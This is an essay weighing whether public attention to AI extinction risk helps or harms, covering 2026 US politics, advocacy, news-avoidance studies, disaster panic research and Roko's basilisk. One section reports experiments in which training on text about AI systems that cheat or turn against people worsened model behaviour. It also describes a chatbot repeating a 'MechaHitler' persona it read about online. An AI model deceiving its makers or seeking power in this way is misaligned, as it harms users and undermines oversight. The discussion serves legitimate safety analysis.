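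President Donald Trump initially said that he was worried about what would happen if the United States failed to win the AI race, not about AI causing human extinction, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). On September 29, he invited the heads of the main AI companies to a meeting at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology.

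Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, work with an independent auditor to check them, and set up board committees to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord states that turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Part of the purpose was clearly to reassure the public. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reported that, on the same day,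 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose main job was to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It would also deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported that he also assigned it to protect Americans' interests.

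Public fear very probably brought about the September 29 meeting, since the meeting's purpose was to address that fear. A government can respond to fear by reducing the danger or by reassuring people, and the accord did some of both. An outside auditor could catch a dangerous system if the company grants enough access and somebody acts on the findings, but a voluntary accord guarantees neither. If the task force leads companies to race harder, public fear will have helped raise the risk.

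*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that leading Democrats were again demanding restrictions on November 25, this time in response to news stories about safety alarms inside AI companies. After 11 weeks, people in Washington were still discussing AI risk, but these Democrats did not yet have the restrictions they wanted.

### Reaching lawmakers without alarming the public

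If specialists could persuade lawmakers in private, there would be less need to frighten the public. Gabriel Alfour devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most policymakers and ordinary people have never heard of extinction risk from AI. Alfour thinks AI policy groups wrongly assume that these people have heard the argument and need persuading, and therefore worry too much about seeming respectable.

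Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and some advised it to focus on current issues. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them, almost three-quarters, supported its campaign for binding regulation. This shows that some politicians will listen, but lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation, and adding one's name to a campaign takes much less effort than fighting for a law.

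ControlAI wrote to these politicians directly, so it did not need frightened voters to get a hearing. Someone who wants to spare the public could cite this in support of communicator restraint, which here would mean telling only the people who can act. But politicians who privately agree may do nothing until voters raise the subject, and ControlAI itself also advertises to the general public.

Nate Soares, whose Harvard audience raised its estimates of the risk after hearing him speak, thinks people who fear extinction should say so plainly. In his experience, many of them talk to politicians about something that sounds more respectable, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He argues that listeners dismiss the worry if the speaker seems ashamed of it, but take it seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and sensible. He says that talking about a milder danger also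 confuses people trying to understand the situation and starts needless quarrels with people who would have agreed about extinction.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares says politicians saw it as an attempt to burden a promising young industry with rules that suited established companies. He had wanted its supporters to present it openly as a response to an extinction threat, and recalls thinking that this would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the debate.

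Some people who share Soares's fear of AI disagree with him. They say that a tougher bill would have been easier to attack, and that politicians hear so many wild claims that they learn to ignore them. They also think Washington has become more receptive mainly because AI has become more capable. If they're right, Soares gives courage too much credit. Both sides rely largely on private conversations that outsiders can't check. Solender's anonymous Democrat fits the critics' account, and ControlAI's 112 supporters fit Soares's. Soares's advice doesn't require anyone to exaggerate, since someone who puts the risk at 10% can say that just as plainly.

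### Small protests

Few people had joined street protests about AI before the September warnings. About 300 people joined one in London in February 2026, and a protest in San Francisco the next month was smaller. If just one in 100,000 of the roughly 46 million Americans who think AI could almost certainly destroy humanity attended the same protest, it would draw 460 people.

Campaigners who hand out leaflets say that between a quarter and a half of the people they talk to are open to the idea of extinction risk. They say the strongest resistance comes from people who believe that social change is impossible. One premise of the case for discouraging interest is that the public is powerless. The campaigners' account suggests that this belief may be partly self-fulfilling, because people who think they can't affect the outcome don't get involved, and politicians then conclude that few voters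 care.

Campaigners disagree about whether small protests are worth holding. Some fear that onlookers will associate the cause with cranks or vandals before they have heard the argument. Others want an organisation in place before a disaster makes people pay attention. They point to Germany, where a strong environmental movement helped to turn the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident into mass protests, while many other countries saw very little protest. Large protests can also appear with little build-up, as they did against a US bill on online piracy. The low turnouts show that worry about AI had led very few people to act together by early 2026, but they don't reliably predict what people would do after a visible catastrophe.

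### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Since 2023, critics have complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. Richards and colleagues argued that institutions, like people, have only so much attention to give. They may be right, but talk of extinction could instead draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or could make people more interested in AI's other dangers.

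*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

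Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of one, but people stayed concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about those harms than about extinction. If the headlines had greatly distracted people from present harms, a study this large would very likely have detected it.

However, this shows only that people can worry about two things in a survey, where they don't have to choose between them. A newspaper editor may drop a story on biased hiring software to run one on extinction, and the experiments could not detect that because the researchers chose what everyone read. Nor could they show how legislators divide their time or donors their money. The House did have to choose when it had four working days left before an election. A few headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

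Grant records from 2023 suggest that interest in extinction from AI did not crowd out funding for work on AI's present harms. That interest rose sharply in the spring. In August, the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

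Policy did not narrow to extinction risk either. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Between June and November of that year, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. The best counterexample is a summit in Britain, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Its organisers said that countries could handle problems such as bias through their own policies and existing international bodies.

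Google search results were also mixed. In one statistical model, when interest in AI extinction rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model can't rule out that some other event drove several kinds of search at once, and foundations take months to decide on grants, so funding could have shifted later. But severe distraction should have left some sign in the grants, laws or searches of 2023, and there was very little.

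### Whether warnings encourage people to build AI

Anyone who explains why superintelligence would be dangerous also has to explain how powerful it would be, and some listeners will decide to build it themselves. Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, and Sam Altman praised it early in 2015. That December, they helped found OpenAI. Altman, who was in a position to know, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for much longer, was critical in the decision to start the company, though Altman may have been teasing a critic.

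Amodei reasons similarly in his account of Anthropic. He writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, so Anthropic set out to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Coxon described similar reasoning among researchers at both companies. People who believe that AI is both dangerous and inevitable have a reason to want to control it themselves, and each new company gives the others more reason to hurry.

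Speeding up the race to build advanced AI may be the most serious harm that warnings about AI have done. How much harm they did depends on what would have happened without them. DeepMind, now owned by Google, started in 2010, four years before Bostrom's book, and the technology was becoming valuable enough to attract investors who had never thought about extinction. The warnings may therefore have only started the race a few years sooner.

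The harm also came from reaching a small number of rich and technically skilled people, who already know the argument and are the least likely to follow advice meant for the general public. A nurse or a bus driver who hears about AI risk in 2026 will not found a rival to OpenAI. Governments are a more realistic worry now. Trump spoke of winning the race when asked about extinction, and a government that hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that it must build it first. But presidents have advisers, so keeping voters uninformed would not keep the idea from presidents.

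### Whether fear leads to bad laws

Opponents of heavy regulation use the word "technopanic" for an outbreak of public fear that is out of proportion to the danger and pushes politicians to restrict a new technology. They worry that politicians who want to be seen to act will pass rules that don't address the danger and are hard to repeal once the fear has passed.

Some AI bills have the faults that this argument predicts. Lawfare, which covers law and security, noted that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a single, unchanging technology, so their definitions may not fit later models. The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. AI already exceeds people at many mental tasks and falls short at others, so prosecutors and companies could disagree for years about whether a system qualified, with prison sentences at stake.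 Legislators who know little about AI are also likely to write poor laws about it, and Solender's anonymous Democrat, who leads the party's members on a House committee, said it would be "a waste" for their staff to learn a lot about AI when a special committee could do it for them.

Even a good law can lead to deaths if it slows AI down. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so if advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. That is 0.075% of the world's eight billion people, so the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks an extra year would remove at least a hundredth of it, or 0.1 percentage points, should therefore accept the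 delay. A law that delayed AI by a year without making it safer would lead to those deaths without reducing the risk.

So far, Congress has shown more signs of doing too little about AI than of panicking. Its leaders showed no urgency at the height of the alarm, and the most drastic bill had little chance of passing. Most Americans who worry about AI want independent safety standards, which would restrict AI much less than a ban would. A quieter debate would not necessarily produce better laws, because AI companies would still lobby, and legislators would hear more from them and less from anyone else.

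### Whether warnings work as advertising

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". He imagines Ford warning in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same when it published a report on AI systems that improve themselves.

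Newport then argues that if the companies believe their products may cause widespread harm, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He says this publicity damages the mental health of tens of millions of people, but he gives no measurement.

It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies' warnings are self-serving. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and some investors valued the company at as much as $2 trillion. Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to draw accusations that he was marketing Anthropic or trying to lock in its dominance, since large companies can follow strict rules more easily than small ones. Amodei acknowledges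 that people accuse Anthropic of hype.

But Newport leaves out the possibility that the companies believe the danger is real and that stopping alone would leave AI to people who take less care. This belief could be both self-serving and sincere. One of Newport's readers made another good objection, pointing out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their product posed grave risks and hid it. If AI companies learn that the public punishes them for admitting a danger, they will have a reason to do the same.

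The advertising theory also fits some speakers better than others. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he resigned to issue his warning. After leaving Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Josh Engels and Joe Benton warned that AI was moving too fast, and both joined a nonprofit that measures AI's dangers. Their warnings may have enriched their former employers, but that was hardly the motive.

Newport wants companies to explain what their products do, justify the costs and commit to not causing a catastrophe. He does not ask the public to stop thinking about the danger, and customers who ignored it would find it harder to tell whether a company was keeping that commitment.

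### Whether writing about hostile AI makes AI hostile

Some people want less public discussion of AI risk because AI systems learn from it. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text often describes AI systems deceiving their makers and seizing power, the model may learn that AIs behave this way. When developers later train it to act as an AI assistant, it could imitate that behavior.

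Experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave the idea some support. Researchers trained models on extra documents about AI systems that cheat or turn against people, and the models behaved worse in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. The usual later training to make models helpful and honest weakened these effects but did not always remove them.

Online posts about a chatbot's bad behavior may already have led its next version to repeat it. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, at one point called itself "MechaHitler". People wrote about this online, and the next version of Grok read their posts and also called itself MechaHitler. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives this example and blames the engineers, not the people who posted. It argues that somebody will always say worrying things about AI on the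 internet, so a safety plan that depends on nobody doing so is hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could work out for itself that resources are useful, or that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off.

That last point answers only part of the worry. An AI may know that seizing power would be useful without tending to do it, just as most people know how to steal but don't. The experiments concern this tendency, which text could also affect in a very intelligent system.

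Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they argue that silence is a bad remedy. Developers choose the text their models are trained on, so they can leave out stories about hostile AI or add more about well-behaved AI without asking anyone to stop talking. Even if people did stop, decades of science fiction about murderous machines would remain in libraries and online. And people who only read or worry about AI risk add nothing to the training text, so concern about its effects gives them no reason to stop.

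## Testing whether advice to avoid the topic would work and be fair

Even if public attention to AI existential risk did more harm than good, advising people to avoid the subject would help only if they followed the advice and felt better for it. It would also have to be fair to them, because they would be ignoring something that might kill them.

### Who would give the advice and who would hear it

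It is hard to think of a good messenger for this advice. AI companies would benefit from a less interested public, so many people would distrust the advice from them. Safety researchers would have to tell people that the danger is serious and that they should forget about it, which would probably frighten them more. Doctors have the public's trust, but the patients who raise the subject with them are mostly suffering already, and a doctor would be advising each patient personally rather than addressing the public.

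The advice would also tend to reach the wrong people. The University of Zurich's *Bad News* cites the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, which found that the share of people who actively avoid the news rose from 29% in 2017 to 40% in 2025. These people would miss much of a public campaign and need it least. Someone who reads AI forums every night would probably hear the advice but might find it hardest to follow.

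Advice to avoid a subject has to name it, which can introduce the subject to people who hadn't heard of it. If a campaign reaches 1,000 people, 700 of whom have already heard that AI might cause extinction, and one in ten of those 700 follows the advice, the campaign spares 70 people further worry and introduces 300 others to the idea. Even if none of those 300 reads any further, the campaign reduces overall distress only if continued attention hurts a person more than four times as much as a first mention does. That is possible, since a brief mention may hardly bother anyone. As more people hear the warnings elsewhere, the campaign will introduce fewer people to the idea, but following the advice will then mean trying to stop thinking about something they already know.

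### The ban on Roko's basilisk

The forum LessWrong once tried to stop its members from discussing a frightening idea about AI. In July 2010, a member called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence that would do what humanity, on reflection, would want. Such an AI might wish it had come into existence sooner, so that it could have prevented more suffering. It could not change the past, but people in the past could try to predict its behaviour. If they expected it to punish everyone who knew about existential risks and did not give all their spare money to reducing them, some of them might give more. The AI would therefore have a reason to commit itself to the punishment. Roko thought it would particularly target people who had considered this argument, since they could best predict what it would do.

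If Roko was right, reading the post put the reader in danger. People later called the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko meant it as a reason not to build that kind of AI, according to *Roko's Basilisk*, a history of the affair on the Alignment Forum.

Most members who replied rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did earlier uses resources and changes nothing. Some theories of rational choice do allow an agent to carry out a threat after the event, if the threat worked only because its target could predict that the agent would. But the target would need very detailed knowledge of how the AI reasons, which no human has. People could also adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail, which would leave the AI with no reason to threaten them.

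Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, replied angrily and partly in capital letters. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject. The ban lasted about five years. He gave two reasons at the time. Roko had mentioned that someone at the institute where Yudkowsky worked was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want others to have them. He also did not want people to think about such an AI in so much detail that it gained a motive to blackmail them.

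In 2014, Yudkowsky said that he had never believed Roko's version of the argument. He had worried that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he thought nobody could benefit from reading about it, so he saw no downside to deleting the post. He also said that shouting at Roko had been foolish.

The ban made the idea famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor added it to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a website often critical of the forum, and took the deletion as proof that members believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, attributes much of what followed to the ban, which left members little opportunity to explain on their own site that they did not believe the argument. RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so journalists who looked up LessWrong found RationalWiki's version first, according to an answer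 in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022). In 2014, the magazine *Slate* called the idea the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

Deletions on the forum also provoked resistance. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a member called waitingforgodel announced a website that would show posts as soon as moderators removed them. The member also threatened to lobby for a law that would make a dangerous AI more likely if moderators deleted more posts.

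Yudkowsky was right that the idea could distress people. Besides the colleague with nightmares, at least one blogger later wrote that they had come to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture anyone who kept trying to save the world. These cases seem rare, but the ban exposed far more people to the idea than a post on a small forum would have.

Yudkowsky's reason for the ban does not apply to warnings about extinction. He deleted Roko's post because he thought that knowing about it could not help anyone, whereas public knowledge of AI existential risk might lead to safer AI. He has spent much of his life trying to get people to pay attention to that risk.

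### When censorship backfires

The basilisk is memorable partly because the ban failed. Few people hear of bans that succeed, so most famous attempts at censorship are failures. A commenter on the LessWrong post about misconceptions made this objection, citing a Reddit technology forum where a program had deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. The Alignment Forum history also warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

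China's internet censorship provides better evidence, because researchers can measure what people do before and after a block. In September 2014, the government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts found that the block interrupted the habits of millions of people, and that more of them began to use software that evades the country's filters. The software also let them reach Twitter and Facebook, which had been blocked for years. Some users who had shown no interest in politics then began to discuss the protests and talk with activists.

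Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect mainly when censorship is sudden and blunt. People wanted Instagram enough to learn how to get around the filters, but most had not bothered to do the same years earlier to read Twitter. The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports tools for getting around censorship, notes that China's filters work most of the time. They make information less convenient to reach, which is enough to deter most people.

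A public ban on discussing AI risk would probably increase interest in it, especially while the subject was already in the news. Platforms might well reduce interest by showing people fewer posts about extinction without telling them. Advice to avoid the topic should provoke less resistance than a ban, but curious people could still look into it as easily as before.

### What people gain and lose by looking away

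People avoid a lot of unpleasant information without being advised to. In *Information Avoidance*, a review of research on this behaviour, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) count people as actively avoiding information only if they know it is available and either have free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free. By this definition, someone who has never heard of AI risk is not actively avoiding information about it.

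In one experiment, people could learn whether they carried either of two herpes viruses. About 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder virus, and 16% did so for the one they considered more serious. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Fear kept 23% of that group from returning, or about 4% of everyone tested.

This behaviour puzzled economists because in the standard theory, information cannot make anyone worse off, since people can ignore it if it doesn't help them make a decision. Its value for decisions, v, is therefore never below zero. But if people also care about what they believe, and knowing something causes them distress d, the information is worth v − d to them, and avoiding it is reasonable whenever d is larger than v.

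Many people could reasonably put AI existential risk in this category. Knowing about it might lead them to save slightly less for retirement, as the calculation for a 10% risk suggested, but it won't improve many of their other decisions, so v is small. For someone who lies awake over it, d is large.

This calculation leaves out the effect on other people. If a person's attention also benefits everyone else by an amount e, because it adds to the pressure for safer AI, then its value to society is v + e − d. People who think only of themselves will ignore e. Golman and colleagues describe the same problem with infectious diseases, where someone afraid to take a test may be happier not knowing but can go on to infect somebody else. The comparison is imperfect because an infected person may harm a partner directly, while one voter's withdrawal matters little unless many others withdraw too.

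People also avoid information selectively. In an older experiment, participants listened to speeches through static and could press a button to reduce it. Smokers pressed it more eagerly when the speech denied that smoking was linked to cancer than when it supported the link. Someone who avoids distressing news about AI may similarly keep reading reassuring articles, and form a belief based on which articles were pleasant to read. Golman and colleagues think such avoidance contributes to political polarisation, and so may keep legislators from dealing with problems such as climate change.

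Avoiding information has practical benefits. Investors who don't look at their portfolios when prices are falling may be less likely to sell in a panic, and a nervous student may do worse in an exam after a bad practice test. A person who tends to overreact to AI news could make better decisions by reading less of it.

### What happened when people gave up news and social media

Several experiments have measured what people gain from avoidance, though none asked people to avoid AI in particular. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. They had selected participants who were willing to leave for less than $102, and more than 90% of the paid group stayed away as agreed.

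Those who left scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, which covered happiness, anxiety and depression. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person down to about the 42nd percentile. They did not compensate by reading more news elsewhere. Their views on policy became less polarised, and the researchers found no effect on whether they voted. About 80% said leaving had been good for them.

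A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller gains. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left a site for six weeks with people who left for one. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations among nearly 20,000 Facebook users and by 0.041 among more than 15,000 Instagram users, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. By comparison, a typical psychological treatment improves emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations. People more engaged in politics did not benefit significantly more, so the experiment gives little reason to think that escaping political news caused the improvement. Only about 6% of what people saw on Facebook that year was about politics.

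Experiments with news itself have had mixed results. In the most direct test, researchers asked several hundred Americans to give up all news for a week and compared them with people who carried on as usual. This had no significant effect on anxiety, anger, physical wellbeing or political knowledge. Asking people in Poland to follow more news than usual for two weeks made no difference to wellbeing either. But the Americans who were supposed to give up news still visited news websites 3.9 times a day on average, compared with 5.2 for the others. News made up only about 3% of the websites participants visited before the experiments, so even full compliance would not have changed their days much.

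*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) describes an experiment in which 3,395 people in France and Germany were asked to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. People who followed news organisations learned more about current affairs than people who followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. Regular notifications probably gave them news more steadily than the Polish participants got it from a general instruction to follow more news.

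The closest comparison to avoiding a single frightening subject is avoiding Covid-19 news during the pandemic. Kiki de Bruin and colleagues surveyed 2,257 people in the Netherlands several times about taking breaks from that news. Avoiding it was associated with better mental wellbeing, according to PsyPost's *News avoidance during the COVID-19 pandemic is associated with better mental well-being*. But the researchers did not choose who took breaks, so people who were coping well may have found it easier to stop checking.

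Avoiding reading about AI existential risk would probably improve the average person's mood very little, since the topic is a small part of what most people read. The benefit could be much greater for the few who are in real distress. That is a reason to offer them help, but it gives everyone else little reason to avoid the topic.

### Whether the public panics

Decisions to hold back warnings often rely on the belief that frightened people lose control. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces this idea through disaster films to *Panic in the Streets*, a 1950 thriller in which officials try to contain an outbreak in New Orleans without letting the city find out. In such films, experts work in secret because they think the public's reaction would be worse than the disaster. Those in the effective altruism movement who expected blunt warnings about AI to cause social havoc made a similar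 prediction.

But research on real disasters led Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the sociology of disasters, to conclude that people seldom flee in panic. When they do, they usually believe that they are about to be trapped, that a way out is still open but closing, and that nobody will help them. *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (Clarke, 2003) also describes panic as quite rare, at least in the United States. People in danger more often stay with their families, look for information and help strangers. The writer Rebecca Solnit, in an interview that the security expert Schneier quotes in *Elite Panic*, says that decades of cautious research gave the leading sociologists of disaster great confidence in human nature and a deep distrust of official institutions.

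Some of that distrust concerns how officials behave when they expect panic. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) suggest that people in power may fear public panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Their examples include the anthrax attacks of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing deadly bacteria to American politicians and journalists. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and a set of examples can't show how often officials make these mistakes. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives. He later said he had been trying to avoid panic.

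### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Reassurance can do more harm than alarm when people have a way to protect themselves. In early 2009, months of small earthquakes worried people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician was predicting a large one. On March 31, the government's civil protection agency held a meeting of experts there, largely to calm the public. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the agency's deputy head, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the small tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine.

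Small tremors slightly raise the chance of a large earthquake, although most series of them end without a disaster. On April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:30 a.m. and killed 309 people. There had been two tremors in the preceding hours, and many local families traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Some survivors said their relatives had stayed in bed because of the official reassurance.

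A court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. Judges later cleared the scientists and shortened his sentence. Nobody can know exactly how many people would otherwise have slept outside. Officials could have truthfully said that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and that old stone buildings were dangerous. Residents could then have decided for themselves whether to spend a cold night in the car. The case does not show that officials should have predicted the earthquake or told everyone to leave.

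Unlike an earthquake, AI existential risk has no date, and there is no safe place to go. According to Quarantelli, people run when they can see an escape route closing, so fear of AI is unlikely to cause a stampede. It could still cause slower harm, such as months of dread or a neglected pension, which the research on panic does not cover. Nor does that research rule out mistakes like those of the Americans who drove long distances instead of flying after September 2001, some of whom died even though they weren't panicking in the sociologists' sense.

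Financial markets may be an exception to the finding that panic is rare. Investors who expect others to sell have a reason to sell first, even if they don't believe the bad news. A fall in share prices is therefore one of the more plausible kinds of havoc AI warnings could cause.

The lack of an escape route also changes the harm false reassurance does. Residents of L'Aquila could have saved their own lives by sleeping outside. A person who hears that AI is safe loses little personal protection, because individuals have few ways to protect themselves, but becomes less likely to support measures that could protect everyone. That harm would be much harder to see, because no survivor could identify a particular night when a different choice would have mattered.

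### Information hazards and the right not to know

People may have reasons other than fear of panic to withhold what they know. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. His 2011 catalogue includes data that would help someone do damage, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus; attention hazards, where pointing out an idea helps an attacker who might otherwise have overlooked it; and information that simply makes the person who receives it unhappy.

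Warnings about AI can involve more than one of these hazards. Instructions for building a more dangerous system would be hazardous in the same way as the virus sequence, so researchers have a good reason to keep them private. A general statement that AI might cause extinction gives an attacker much less help, though it did attract some ambitious people to the technology. For most of the public, the hazard is that hearing this makes them unhappy.

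Bostrom allowed that, despite the hazards he listed, almost unlimited freedom to speak and inquire might still be the best policy, partly because each exception weakens a norm of honesty that people depend on. The Alignment Forum history quotes his remark that often "the best response is no response", which means carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. If Yudkowsky had followed that advice in 2010, far fewer people would have heard of the basilisk. Bostrom evidently thought the benefits of warning about superintelligence outweighed the hazard, since he wrote *Superintelligence*.

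The argument for sparing people bad news is stronger in medicine. Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disorder, and the child of someone who has it has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Decades before symptoms appear, a genetic test can show whether someone has inherited the disease, but there is no cure, and most people at risk choose not to take the test. The 1997 Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and biomedicine, entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but also requires doctors to respect the wishes of those who would rather not know. Golman and colleagues note that people at risk of a genetic disease may live perfectly happy lives until symptoms or a test result force them to face it.

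AI existential risk resembles Huntington's disease for someone who expects a catastrophe and sees no way to affect it. Such a person may reasonably not want constant reminders, and it is unkind to insist on telling them the latest estimate over dinner. A right not to know therefore supports some restraint in private life, but it is hard to apply to public speech, because a news broadcast also reaches people who don't want to hear it.

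But the medical right is a right to choose. Doctors tell people at risk that a test exists, explain what it could reveal, and let them decide. Someone who has never heard of the disease hasn't made that choice. Even offering the choice can reveal the disease, because anyone asked "Would you like to know whether you carry the family disease?" learns that there is one.

People's views about telling relatives also weaken the analogy. In a survey of Jewish women that Golman and colleagues describe, at least 97% thought that someone who learns of a hereditary disease has a duty to tell relatives at risk if the disease is preventable, and 85% thought so even if it is not. Experts disagree about whether anyone can prevent an AI catastrophe, but most of these women thought relatives should be told about a disease whether or not it was preventable. The survey covered one group of women and asked about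 close family members, so it doesn't show what the public would want to hear from strangers about AI.

A Huntington's result also affects mainly one person and their family, so that person can choose not to know it without putting their neighbours in greater danger. But the danger to everyone may grow if the whole public chooses not to know about AI.

### The right to know and to vote

People generally expect to hear about dangers that others impose on them. Surgeons have to explain the risks before a patient agrees to an operation. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who had known little about the chemicals nearby. Two years later, the United States passed a law requiring companies to report hazardous chemicals to surrounding communities. The law gives residents this information even though they may not understand the chemistry and may be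 happier not thinking about it, and it lets them decide what to do with it.

AI companies could expose everyone to a danger, and they can't ask eight billion people for consent. Voting is the nearest substitute. Citizens who don't know about a risk can't vote on it or judge whether their elected officials are handling it well.

Voters leave interest rates and the safety of nuclear reactors to specialists, but legislators appoint or supervise those specialists and can change the rules if the specialists fail. Much of the expertise on advanced AI, by contrast, belongs to people who work for the companies that build it, and many of them own shares in those companies. If the public withdraws, these companies, their investors and a few officials will make the decisions with less scrutiny. Golman and colleagues point out that executives sometimes avoid learning about misconduct so that they can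 deny responsibility, and that others tend to judge them less harshly when they didn't know. An uninterested public would make it easier for politicians to avoid learning about AI for the same reason.

Another objection to public involvement is that people might understand the danger too poorly to help. In a LessWrong discussion, an academic said that taxi drivers and strangers at parties had easily grasped the basic argument that anything smarter than people could outwit them. Another member pointed out that it is also easy to convince many people that aliens visit Earth, and argued that there are many more ways to make the AI situation worse than better. Both could be right, because understanding why something is dangerous is much easier than designing a good law about it, but voters usually only need to understand the danger.

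Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. One reader called the prediction of social havoc "odd and patronising" and asked why it would not apply equally to climate change, which much of the public now understands. Another replied that climate change illustrated the danger, because it became a partisan issue in the United States and many politicians now feel obliged to oppose any action on it. That danger is real, especially since concern about AI has already risen among liberals but not conservatives. But the reply concerns political strategy and doesn't show that ordinary people are too fragile to hear the truth.

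Those who want to protect people from distress also need to explain why they single out AI. Another LessWrong member observed that the forum's arguments against religion could push some believers into a serious psychological crisis, yet nobody there proposed discouraging those arguments. The same is true of reporting on war, cancer and climate change. A rule against all frightening subjects would remove much of what citizens need to know. Singling out AI would need some special justification, such as proof that the subject is unusually distressing or unusually useless to know about, and the evidence so far supports neither claim.

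### Free choice and concealment

Most of these objections do not apply to a person who decides to stop reading about AI existential risk. They know that the subject exists and roughly what people are worried about. They can change their mind at any time, and they can still vote for a candidate who takes the risk seriously. Nobody has deceived them or gained power over them. Their choice is still a small loss to everyone else, but no one can follow every danger, and a nurse who ignores AI and spends the time on her patients has not wronged anybody.

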